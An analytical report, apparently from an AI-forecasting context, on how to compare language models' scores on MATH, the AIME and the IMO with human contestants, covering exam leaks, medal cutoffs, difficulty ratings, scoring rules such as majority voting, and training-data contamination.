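The rules change again in 2027. Once a student has qualified for the AIME, the AMC score will no longer count towards the olympiads. MAA is also dropping AIME II, moving the exam to commercial test centres and splitting its three hours into two 90-minute halves. These changes will simplify the USAMO marker, but scores from 2027 on may not be comparable with earlier ones.

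### Leaked papers

Cheating affects the top of the distribution most. Tatler reports that more than 250 students had perfect scores on the 2025 AMC 12A, compared with at most 46 in any earlier year. The threshold for the top 1% on that paper was a perfect 150. For comparison, MAA's *2011 AMC 10 A and B Contest Score Distributions* show 16 perfect scores on one paper and 26 on the other, or 0.02% and 0.08% of entrants.

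Better preparation could explain some of the increase, but Tatler's reporters also found people selling exam papers and answers on dozens of Discord servers. MAA has acknowledged leaks in its entry-level contests and told Tatler it had confirmed violations and disqualified students, but gave no number. *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026), from another school newspaper, El Estoque, quotes a student who compared the 2018 and 2023 score distributions and found that very high and perfect scores had become more common while the middle had hardly changed. The student called this suspicious but not definitive.

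The 2026 AIME II also leaked. Tatler verified that someone posted it online at 5:46 a.m. Pacific time on the day of the contest, about five hours before it began. No one has published an estimate of how many contestants used the leak.

With about 5,500 entrants, the top 1% is only 55 people. If 50 students with leaked answers scored 14 or 15, they could fill almost the whole group and raise its threshold by a point or more, but they would barely move the median. The higher threshold would be harder for a model to reach and would make a 13 earned without cheating look more ordinary than it is. For recent years, the median and the top quarter are safer markers than the top 1%.

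Leaks on the AMC also affect who enters the AIME. Cheating raises the AMC cutoff and excludes some honest students, while the cheaters who take their places may score poorly on the AIME without leaked answers. This could lower some parts of the AIME score distribution while leaked AIME papers raise others, so no simple correction will recover what the distribution would have been without cheating.

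### Who the entrants are

AIME entrants are young. The AMC 12 is open only to students under 19 and a half, and the AMC 10 to those under 17 and a half. In 2010, two-thirds of AIME entrants were in the eleventh or twelfth grade, and 79% were boys. Adults don't take the exam, including the mathematicians and engineers people may have in mind when they hear "the top 1% of humans".

The pool is also mostly American. MAA's domestic contests admit students at schools in the United States and Canada. Students elsewhere can enter through partner organisations and qualify for the AIME, but MAA does not include their results in its system. Strong contestants from countries with their own olympiad programmes may never take the AIME.

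Finally, the entrants chose to compete, and nearly all of them had first passed a selective exam. The median AIME score is therefore well inside the human range and can't be used to represent a novice's performance.

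## Reading IMO medal cutoffs and lining up the three tests

The IMO provides the baselines near the top of the human range, and the score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year. The Jury, made up of all the national team leaders and a chair, sets the medal cutoffs after approving everyone's marks.

### How the Jury picks a cutoff

The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) allow no more than half the contestants to win medals unless two-thirds of the Jury agree, and require gold, silver and bronze to be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. With 600 contestants, that means about 50 gold medals, 100 silver and 150 bronze. Contestants without a medal receive an honourable mention if they get all seven points on at least one problem.

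Many contestants have the same total, so the Jury can rarely hit these numbers exactly. In 2026, half the field was 333 people. There were 313 contestants with more than 16 points and another 36 with exactly 16, so the Jury had to stop 20 medals short of half or go 16 over. It went over, as it had in each of the three previous years. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that assuming the Jury never exceeds half gives the wrong bronze cutoff for 17 of the 41 Olympiads from 1986 to 2026. In 2015 the Jury began voting from charts that show the medal numbers but not the corresponding scores, which makes it harder for leaders to favour their own students.

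Ties distorted the number of gold medals most in 2025. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* ranks a contestant with 35 points joint 27th, so 26 people scored higher. There were 72 golds, so 46 people had exactly 35. One-sixth of that year's 321 medals would have been about 54 golds, but the Jury could only choose either 26 or 72.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 609 | 630 | 666 |
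| Countries | 108 | 110 | 117 |
| Gold cutoff | 29 | 35 | 29 |
| Silver cutoff | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bronze cutoff | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Gold, silver and bronze medals | 58, 123, 145 | 72, 104, 145 | 55, 105, 189 |
| Share of contestants with a medal | 53.5% | 51.0% | 52.4% |
| Perfect scores (42 points) | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The medal cutoffs for 2024 and 2025 are from the IMO's *Results*, and those for 2026 are from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Peng, in the South China Morning Post, reported one perfect score for 2024, and the newspaper Dawn (2025) reported five for 2025. Seven contestants had perfect scores in 2026, including three from China, two from the United States and one from the United Kingdom.

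Unlike the medal cutoffs, a perfect score isn't set by a Jury vote, but the number of contestants who reach it still depends on how hard the exam is. In 1987, 22 of the 237 contestants scored all 42 points, and the Jury set the gold cutoff at 42.

### One score, three medals

A score of 24 won gold in 2021, silver in 2024 and bronze in 2025. The 2021 paper was very hard, and contestants averaged 28% of the available points, compared with 44% in 2025. Since 2000, the gold cutoff has ranged from 24 to 35.

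A medal's colour may have little to do with performance, as one contestant's results in 2025 and 2026 show. In 2025 the student got full marks on problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 and one point on each of the others, for a total of 30, joint 100th place and a silver medal. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2026 shows the same student with full marks on the same four problem numbers, one point on problem 6 and none on problem 2. The total of 29 was one point lower but earned joint 40th place and a gold medal.

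Cutoffs can also move because the field changes. The 2026 contest had record numbers of contestants and countries, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). It had 36 more contestants than the 2025 contest, which adds 18 medals if half the field wins one. If all 36 additional contestants scored below the bronze cutoff, those 18 medals would go to students who would not have won one in a smaller field. The cutoff could fall even though the problems were just as hard and the other contestants did as well as before.

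A model's score should therefore be compared with the cutoffs for the paper it took. A score of 30 earns silver on the 2025 paper but would have earned gold in 2024 or 2026. The cutoff still reflects only what people found hard. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" because gold is easier for AI on a paper that happens to suit AI systems but gives people trouble.

Some changes in the cutoffs don't affect a solver that gets either full marks or nothing on each problem. Its total is always a multiple of seven, so in all three years it would have needed five problems for gold, four for silver and three for bronze. For example, it needs four problems for silver whether the cutoff is 22, 23 or 28, because three problems give 21 points and four give 28.

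A single point of partial credit can change which medal a score earns. Four full solutions and one extra point made 29, which was enough for gold in 2024 and 2026. Google's system solved four problems in 2024, scoring 28, and missed gold by one point.

### Whom an IMO percentile ranks

The IMO gives each contestant a percentile, the share of the other contestants who did no better. In 2025, 72 of the 630 contestants, or 11.4%, scored at least 35, but the percentile for that score was 95.9%, which could be misread as the top 4%. The percentile is that high because the 46 contestants tied on 35 count as doing no better than one another. As with the AIME, the share who scored at least as high is clearer.

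Neither number measures where a contestant ranks among all teenagers, let alone all people. Contestants must be under about 20 and must not have started university, and their countries normally choose them through a national olympiad. Each country can send at most six, whatever its population.

This limit keeps many strong students out. China's six contestants in 2026 all won gold, and the lowest ranked 28th out of 666. China's seventh-best student could not take part, but might well have beaten most of those who did. Another country's team that year ranged from 40th to 486th. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that each country's best student attends, but doubts that all the contestants are among the best in the world.

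Dividing the 55 gold medallists of 2026 by the world's teenage population would make gold-medal ability look rarer than it is, as with high AIME scores.

An AIME percentile doesn't convert simply to an IMO standing either. The United States has six IMO places for about 5,500 AIME participants, or about one per 900. Other countries choose their six from groups of very different size and strength, and most of their students never take the AIME.

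### What 35 points measured in 2025

The medal a score earns also depends on how difficulty is spread across the six problems. The most detailed ratings come from Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. His *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, though few problems are rated above 50. He rates difficulty for a well-trained student, so even "very easy" problems are beyond most people.

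| Rating | Chen's label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very easy | The easiest level suitable for the IMO |
| 15 | Somewhat easy | Students from the top ten countries should solve it comfortably |
| 25 | Medium | The lowest level at which members of top teams might struggle |
| 35 | Tough | The hardest level suitable for the middle problem of a day |
| 40 | Hard | No country should get full marks from its whole team |
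| 45 | Super hard | Usually only a handful of students solve it |
| 50 | Brutal | Among the hardest problems ever used |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses Chen's difficulty ratings to show that the 2025 paper did not follow this pattern. Five of its problems were rated 25 or lower, and the sixth was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO paper had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems were rated 50.

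| Year | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 24 |
| 2024 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 29 |
| 2025 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 35 |

The very hard problem is easy to understand. The solver must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed without overlaps on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives the full statement.

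An obvious attempt leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered and fills the rest of each row with one strip on each side of the gap. The first and last rows need only one strip each, so this takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. Other arrangements need far fewer, but finding the best one is hard, and proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is a separate difficulty.

Full marks on the other five problems gave exactly 35 points, the gold cutoff. A contestant who dropped a point on any of them had to make it up on problem 6 to win gold. Gold in 2025 therefore mostly rewarded solving easy and medium problems without mistakes. It was weak evidence of how well a contestant would do on problems rated 30 to 45, because the 2025 exam had none in that range.

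The lower cutoff in 2024 arguably required harder mathematics. The easiest way to get 29 points was to solve the four lowest-rated problems, one of which was rated 35, and earn one point on either of the two hard problems. In 2021, three problems rated 20 or below gave 21 points, and the remaining three points had to come from partial credit on much harder problems. Contestants collect points in many ways, but these routes show why the cutoffs alone can't rank the three years by difficulty.

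Epoch AI considered the 2025 IMO a poor test of progress because of this, since the Google and OpenAI systems that scored 35 had solved only problems at a level AI could already reach. The systems did show that they could write five complete proofs.

All of this relies on one person's ratings, which Chen describes as subjective. Contestants' average scores can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Chen rates problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 IMO at 40, even though contestants averaged 2.304 points out of 7 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. Chen explains that the marking scheme for problem 2 was very generous, and that the problem took up so much time that few contestants made a serious attempt at problem 3.

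In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), complains of endless arguments about whether a problem deserves a 10 or a 30, and advises more advanced students to ignore the ratings. That advice is about training, and the ratings are still useful for comparing papers as long as nobody relies on a difference of 5.

### A common scale for the AIME and the IMO

Epoch AI placed AIME and IMO problems on one ten-point scale by combining Chen's ratings with those of the contest-preparation website AoPS. The AoPS ratings cover groups of problems in many contests, and Chen's ratings distinguish more finely between olympiad problems.

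| Problems | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|
| The first three AIME problems | 2 |
| AIME problems 4 to 6 | 3 |
| AIME problems 7 to 10 | 4 |
| AIME problems 11 to 13 | 5 |
| The last two AIME problems | 6 |
| USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 5 to 15 | 7 |
| USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 20 to 35 | 8 |
| USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 40 to 50 | 9 |

Epoch AI leaves out the scale's ratings of 1 and 10. A rating of 1 is for ordinary school word problems, which don't appear in any of the contests Epoch AI uses, and a rating of 10 is for problems generally too hard even for olympiads.

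On this scale, the 2025 IMO had three problems rated 7, two rated 8 and one rated 9, while the 2024 paper had two of each. The difference looks smaller than in Chen's ratings because the 8 category is so broad. It includes both Problem 2 from 2025, which Chen rates 20, and Problem 5 from 2024, rated 35. Chen says top countries often find problems like the first routine but often have trouble with problems like the second.

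The scale also oversimplifies by putting every IMO problem above every AIME problem. The AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* rates the easier first problems of an IMO day at 6, the same as the last two AIME problems, while the wiki's *International Mathematical Olympiad* page rates problems 1 and 4 at 6.5. The wiki's AIME ratings also differ. Its general scale rates the usual AIME problems 1–3 at 2.5, but its entry for the contest rates problems 1–5 at 3. Differences of less than about a point therefore mean little.

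Epoch AI's table doesn't include MATH, but the AoPS ratings show roughly where it belongs. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the easiest problems in MATH to the start of an AMC 8, which AoPS rates 1, and the hardest to AIME problems, which run from about 2 to 6. MATH therefore overlaps with most of the AIME and extends below it, and the IMO starts roughly where both stop.

### Minutes of human work

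Alexander Wei, the researcher who announced OpenAI's 2025 IMO result, ranked the tests by how long top humans need per problem. His scale starts at about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school word problems, and the time per problem increases tenfold with each later test.

| Test | Epoch AI's rating | Minutes a top human needs, according to Wei | Minutes per problem allowed to the people tested |
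|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | not rated | 1 | 3 |
| AIME | 2–6 | 10 | 12 |
| IMO | 7–9 | 100 | 90 |

At 100 minutes each, the six IMO problems would take ten hours, but contestants have only nine, and seven of them still got perfect scores in 2026. Wei's figures for the AIME and the IMO are close to the time the organisers allow, so they may reflect the length of the exams more than the speed of the best people. They also don't show the large differences within each test, such as how much quicker the first AIME problem is than the fifteenth.

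Solving times in minutes can be compared as ratios, so it makes sense to say that an IMO problem takes about ten times as long as an AIME problem, but difficulty ratings only put problems in order. The steps from 2 to 3 and from 8 to 9 may differ in size, so a model that climbed four points one year and one point the next has not necessarily slowed down.

An easier problem can also take longer than a harder one, since a long but routine calculation may take more time than a short solution that is hard to find. Chen's difficulty ratings partly account for this because they include the work of getting the details right.

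### Short answers and graded proofs

A score on MATH or the AIME cannot be converted into an IMO score, because those two tests grade only final answers and the IMO grades proofs. As Epoch AI notes, a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point out of seven on the IMO. Even if every problem on an IMO paper asked for an answer, a contestant who found all six and proved nothing would score at most 6 out of 42, which is below every bronze cutoff on record and would not earn an honourable mention.

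Answer-only scoring can also be harsher. The IMO medallist who took the MATH test lost 10% of the marks to two arithmetic slips. If graders had marked each solution out of seven and taken off one point for each slip, the medallist would have scored 138 out of 140, or nearly 99%.

On Epoch AI's scale, all the problems rated 2 to 6 have short answers and all those rated 7 to 9 need proofs. If a model's accuracy drops sharply from 6 to 7, the cause could be harder mathematics or the need to write a proof, and the scale cannot show which.

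Proof scores also depend on the graders. At the IMO, team leaders and official markers, called coordinators, assess each solution separately and then agree on a mark. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that the marking schemes are confidential and that coordinators discuss cases with one another to keep marks consistent. Graders elsewhere who mark a model's proofs don't have all of these resources, and their marks may well differ from the official ones by a point or so. One point can change a medal. In 2026, 16 of the 55 gold medallists scored exactly 29 points, the minimum for gold.

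To measure how much requiring proofs adds to the difficulty, researchers would need scores from the same people on both kinds of test. They could use USAMO entrants, who have already taken the AIME. But this would cover only students strong enough to qualify for the USAMO, so researchers would learn little about how a typical AIME contestant would do on proofs.

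## Deciding when a model has passed a MATH or AIME marker

The same model can score well above or well below a marker, depending on how testers run it. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested Minerva, a language model that Google had trained on extra mathematical text. With one attempt at each MATH problem, Minerva scored 33.6%, below the 40% marker. When the testers counted only the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, it scored 50.3% and passed the marker.

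### How many attempts to allow

Giving a model one attempt per problem comes closest to contest conditions, since a contestant hands in one answer per problem. A single run can be lucky or unlucky, so Balunovic and colleagues let each model answer every problem four times and average the results, which makes the score more precise without raising the expected score.

Majority voting raises a model's score above its single-attempt average. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that there are many ways to get a problem wrong but very few ways to get it right, so samples tend to agree on the right answer more often than on any one wrong answer. Suppose a test has two problems. A model gets the first right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. It gets the second right 30% of the time, but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer wins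 the vote on the first problem and loses on the second, so the majority score is 50%, compared with an average of 35% on single attempts.

Voting among a model's sampled answers requires no answer key, which is a good reason to accept the resulting score as real. A contestant with time left may also rework a problem and compare the two answers. But nobody can write 64 full solutions to every problem in three hours, and the extra samples multiply the compute needed to answer.

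A tester can also have a second model, called a reward model, rate all the samples, then submit the one with the highest rating. This needs no answer key either, but the score then reflects both models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct and multiplies the estimates, so one doubtful step can greatly lower the solution's rating. Ten steps at 99% each give a rating of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 20%, the rating falls to 0.18.

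Some papers also report how often at least one of many samples is right. On MATH, a smaller version of Minerva scored 27.6% on single attempts, 43.4% by majority vote over 256 samples, and 84.5% when one right answer among the 256 was enough. The last figure can't count as passing a marker, because picking out the right answers would require the answer key. It also includes lucky guesses. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked problems where only one sample was right and the majority vote was wrong, and estimated that 30% of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. On single attempts, the share was about 8% overall and 30% on level 5 problems.

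### Tools, unreleased models and smaller test sets

The students who took the MATH test did their calculations by hand, as AIME contestants do. The test is easier for a model that can run programs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* illustrates this with the last problem of a 2025 AIME paper, which is to count the ordered triples of positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*, none above 3⁶ (729), for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 3⁷. A short program can check all 729³ triples, about 387 million, but a contestant needs number theory. When Epoch AI wrote, no model in its data had solved the problem without code.

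Epoch AI therefore advises readers to disregard AIME scores that involve coding tools. This rules out one of the highest scores on record. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) cites 99.5% on single attempts and 100% by majority vote over eight attempts for OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, both with access to Python. Scores with tools don't give a fair comparison between a model and a contestant, but they still help show which problems an AI product can solve, since its users will normally have the tools switched on.

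Developers often announce results for models that nobody outside the company can use. An internal score shows when a method first worked, but other people can't repeat the test until the model is released, which can be months later. A developer may also release a weaker version first.

Many MATH scores since 2023 cover only 500 of the 5,000 test problems, chosen at random. Lightman and colleagues moved the other 4,500 into their training data because they were collecting several labelled solutions for each training problem and feared that their models would fit those problems too closely. The subset has a similar mix of subjects and difficulty to the full set, but a score of 40% on it has a margin of error of about 4.3 points either way, compared with 1.4 on the full set. Near 90%, the margins are 2.6 and 0.8 points.

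Results for OpenAI's GPT-4 suggest that the subset is neither much easier nor much harder than the full set. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 50.4% on the full set with a prompt containing worked examples. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a score of 48.8% on the subset with a similar prompt. The difference is well within the subset's margin of error.

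The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of problems. Zhou and colleagues list GPT-4 at 42.2% with a basic prompt, 50.4% with worked examples and 53.9% with its earlier answers fed back as hints. Scores from different testers can differ even more. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a MATH score of 60.3% for its later model GPT-4o, while the developers of a rival model reported 81.1% for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The version, the prompt and the set of problems could all have contributed to the 21-point gap.

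### Three dates for 40% on MATH

If answers computed by code count, a model may have passed 40% on MATH as early as December 2021. *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (2021) reports 81.1% accuracy on problems from six of the seven MATH subjects, up from a previous best of 8.8% on those subjects. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, wrote programs to solve the problems.

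It is hard to count that result as passing the marker. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) objects that Sympy, an existing package for symbolic algebra, solved the problems. Codex translated each question into instructions for Sympy, often after the researchers had added a phrase such as "Use sympy" to the question. Translating the questions takes skill, and many students lose marks by setting up the wrong equation, but Sympy then does the part that the MATH students had to do by hand. Lewkowycz and colleagues add that the Codex study's test of an ordinary language model used only 90 MATH problems and changed how the questions were formatted, which makes the score difficult to compare with other MATH scores.

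Models working without code passed the 40% marker in June 2022, well before forecasters expected, when the larger version of Minerva scored 50.3% by majority vote. The smaller version also passed 40% by majority vote in the same paper. Neither version reached 40% on single attempts, and the larger one's score of 33.6% is too far below the marker for chance to explain.

GPT-4 was the first model to score above 40% on single attempts without tools. Zhou and colleagues report 42.2%, and *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports 42.5%. Both papers appeared in August 2023, five months after OpenAI launched the model in mid-March. Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* reported its results on school and professional exams the week it launched. Judged by launch date, GPT-4 passed 40% on single attempts nine months after Minerva did so by majority vote.

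All three dates refer to a score of exactly 40%. The student who set that marker answered only 20 problems, and both of Minerva's scores fall inside the 95% interval for the student's result. So although the crossing dates are clear, we can't tell under either rule whether Minerva was better than the student at these problems.

### From 40% to 90%

Between the two markers, the scoring rule often made more difference than the model. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues reached 78.2% on 500 MATH problems with a system built on GPT-4. They paid people to judge individual steps in model-written solutions, and collected about 800,000 judgements on 75,000 solutions. This method is called process supervision because the judgements cover the reasoning and not only the final answer. They trained a reward model on the judgements, generated 1,860 solutions to each problem, and submitted the one the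 reward model rated highest.

The score of 78.2% is above the 65%, 70% and 75% of the students in the middle of the human table, but well below 90%. The reward model did better than majority voting over the same solutions, and its lead grew with more samples. The researchers didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the score measures how well the system could search through existing attempts. A single attempt by the solution-writing model would have scored much lower.

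Zhou and colleagues got further in August 2023 by combining code with voting. GPT-4 with a code interpreter scored 69.7% on the full test set. Asking it to check each answer by writing more code raised the score to 73.5%, whereas asking it to check in words made almost no difference. They then sampled 16 solutions per problem and took a vote, giving more weight to answers that had passed the code check. This raised the score to 84.3%, twice what GPT-4 had scored with a basic prompt and no code. The system scored above 90% in algebra, prealgebra and number theory, but only 64.9% in geometry.

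A model first scored above 90% on MATH in a single attempt without tools in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 94.8% for o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Even if the score came from the 500-problem subset, its margin of error would be about two points, so the result is safely above 90%.

OpenAI did not release the full o1 that day. It released o1-preview, which scored 85.5%, and a smaller model, o1-mini, which scored exactly 90.0% in Yue and colleagues' later comparison. That counts as a crossing, though a few more wrong answers would have put o1-mini below the marker. The unreleased o1 and the released o1-mini therefore crossed in the same month.

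When a score is this close, whether a model has passed can depend on the rule. Another example is a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also tested in September 2024 and described in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the results for the largest version.

| Rule | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 85.9% | 88.1% |
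| Majority of 8 | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| Best of 8, chosen by a reward model | 89.8% | 92.9% |

Two of the six scores pass 90%. The best score without tools misses by 0.2 points, which is 10 problems out of 5,000.

The MATH problems were already online before these models were tested, so the models could have memorised them. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva for this in several ways. They took the 100 problems that the smaller Minerva had answered correctly with the largest majorities in its vote, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and read the 250 closest passages without finding any of the problems. They also reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, and the model did about as well as on the originals. This is fairly good evidence that Minerva didn't pass the marker through memorisation.

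Checking for memorisation is harder with later models. Lightman and colleagues saw no clear signs of it but couldn't rule it out. Their process-supervised method also beat majority voting on 84 AMC questions published after GPT-4's training data had been collected, scoring 53.2% against 32.8% with 100 samples per question. That was lower than its score on MATH, but this doesn't show that the MATH result was inflated, because the AMC questions may have been harder.

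Even the official training problems can give a model an unfair advantage on the test. Yang and colleagues found a training problem about the remainder when 1 + 2 + ... + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem that is identical except that the divisor is 9. They removed training problems like this one. Developers who leave them in aren't breaking any rule of the dataset, but they are training their models on close copies of some test problems.

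### Three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME

OpenAI tested the same models on the two AIME papers of 2024. The text of its post lists GPT-4o at 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, and the appendix lists it at 9.3% for single attempts and 13.4% for a majority vote over 64 attempts. All three scores are far below that year's average human contestant, who solved between five and six problems. Google's mathematical version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had come closer. Yang and colleagues list it at 7 or 8 of the 30 problems, or about four per paper, depending on the scoring rule.

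With o1 the scores rose steeply:

- On single attempts, o1 solved 74%, or 11.1 problems out of 15. This is far above the average contestant and above the 10 points that marked the top 10% in 2010. It also matches the 11 points that a tutoring vendor gives for the top 2.5% in 2023. But contestants averaged at least a point more in 2024, so the cutoff for that year was probably higher, and o1 may have missed it.
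- By majority of 64, o1 solved 83%, or 12.5 problems. This is just short of the top 1%, which began at 13 in 2023 and averaged 12.7 in 2025.
- When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 samples, o1 solved 93%, or 13.9 problems, and passed the top 1%.

The released o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems (6.7 of 15) on single attempts and 56.7% (8.5 of 15) by majority vote. Under either rule, it beat the average contestant but not the top 10%. In September 2024, figures from the same post could therefore support the claim that AI had reached the level of the average contestant, the top 10% or the top 1%.

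OpenAI described the score of 13.9 as good enough for the top 500 students in the country. About 5,500 students enter each year, so the top 500 is roughly the top 9%, a much lower standard than a score of 13.9.

OpenAI also said that the score was above the USAMO cutoff, which depends partly on the AMC. Under the lowest 2025 threshold, 237, a student with 13.9 on the AIME would need 98 points out of 150 on the AMC 12. A student with o1's majority score would need 112, and one with its single-attempt score would need 126, close to the top 5%. OpenAI's claim assumes a high enough AMC score, which is plausible because the AMC is the easier contest.

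### Whether the models had seen the exam

The 2024 problems had been online for months when OpenAI published these results, and the percentile comparison by Balunovic and colleagues suggested that models had trained on them. In that comparison, many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. The gap was much smaller for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data. Training on the problems therefore explains the gap better than a difference in difficulty between the years.

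The same researchers found in February 2025 that reasoning models' results on older contests carried over well to new ones. A new contest is a strong test for any model released before it. According to *USA* (2026), a paper that uses the AIME to test language agents, students sat AIME I on 6 February 2025 and AIME II on 12 February.

*AgentMath* (2025) lists scores for both years side by side, including these:

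| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.6% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.0% | 39.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zero-7B | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| ToRL-1.5B | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math-Instruct-TIR | 20.0% | 26.7% |

The strongest models lost 3 or 4 percentage points, less than the value of one problem on a 15-problem paper. Human contestants solved about half a problem more on average in 2025, a gain of 3.5 points, so the models fell by perhaps 6 to 8 points relative to people. Some small models lost far more, while others lost nothing or improved. With only 30 problems, some of this variation is luck, but a fall from ten problems to two is hard to explain by luck alone.

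Leaked problems and real ability may both have contributed to a 2024 AIME score. The leak is a reason to distrust small differences on that exam and high scores from small models with no other results. Still, the carry-over suggests that the best models could solve AIME problems they had never seen.

Leaks are less likely to change whether a model passed a marker if it scored far above it. Nobody has measured the effect of leaks on o1's own score, but suppose it was 10 to 20 points too high. The corrected single-attempt score would be 54% to 64%, or about 8 to 10 problems, which is still well above the average contestant but no longer above the top-10% cutoff. The same correction would leave o1-preview with 3.7 to 5.2 problems, below the 2024 average of about 5.7.

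Results on new problems suggest that the jump in September 2024 was real. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 scored under 10% on the Harvard–MIT tournament of February 2025, and that scores rose sharply with o1 and the reasoning models that followed. The tournament's problems couldn't have been in the training data of models released before it, so leaks can't explain the rise.

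However, a new exam can still contain problems that resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME problems and found 8 of the 30 in similar form. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers concluded that the overlap didn't affect the overall results. Contestants may also have practised on the earlier versions.

### Near-perfect scores in 2025 and 2026

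On the 2025 AIME, Google's models went from below the average contestant to above the top 1% within two generations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's July report, gives scores of 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 88.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 2.6 and 13.2 of the 15 problems. The figure for the top 1% of contestants was 84.4%.

Balunovic and colleagues measured scores of 87.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Each score is based on 120 answers, four to each of 30 problems. Treating the answers as independent, as the researchers do, gives margins of error of about 6 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5. Both models count as having passed the human top 1%, although only GPT-5 was clearly above it and Gemini's lead could have been luck.

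By mid-2025, such exams could measure little further progress. Epoch AI combined 105 problems from the 2025 AIME, the Harvard–MIT tournament and a set of mock AIME papers, and found only four that no model had solved. It called this class of problem "very nearly saturated", meaning that most scores were too close to the maximum to separate one model from another. Garre and colleagues say the same of MATH, where leading models score above 90%.

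Wizwand's *Reasoning Score on AIME 2025*, a page that collects published results, lists a perfect score for GPT-5.2 in early 2026. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which the company ran under its own conditions, showed the same model at 96.88% in April 2026, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.13%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because the scores had saturated.

The 2026 exam, with its new problems, was another check for leaks. As of 17 February 2026, Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first with 93.3%, or 14 of 15 problems, while the average contestant solved 6.26. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.6% on the 2026 exam and 95% on the 2025 exam, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 92.7% and 93.1%. Both differences are smaller than one problem, so there is no sign that the 2025 scores depended on leaks. Wizwand is a secondary source and doesn't make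 the scoring rule clear, but all six models it lists scored above 90%.

### The crossings by rule

The date of each crossing in the table is the month when the developer announced the model or researchers published the score, whichever came first. "By" before a month means that the model had passed the marker by then, but another model may have passed it earlier. The model worked without tools unless the rule mentions code or Python.

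| Marker | Rule | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on MATH | Writing programs that use an algebra package; six subjects | Codex | December 2021 (disputed) | 81.1% |
| 40% on MATH | Majority of 64 | Minerva | June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 40% on MATH | Single attempt | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 42.2% |
| 75% on MATH | Best of 1,860, chosen by a reward model; 500 problems | System built on GPT-4 | By May 2023 | 78.2% |
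| 90% on MATH | Single attempt, unreleased model | o1 | September 2024 | 94.8% |
| 90% on MATH | Single attempt, released model | o1-mini | September 2024 | 90.0% |
| 90% on MATH | Majority of 8, with Python | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | By September 2024 | 91.8% |
| Average contestant, AIME 2024 (about 38%) | Single attempt, released model | o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6% |
| Top 10% of AIME entrants (10 of 15, from 2010) | Single attempt, 2024 exam | o1 | September 2024 | 74% |
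| Top 1% of AIME entrants (13 of 15, from 2023) | Majority of 64, 2024 exam | o1 | Not reached | 83% |
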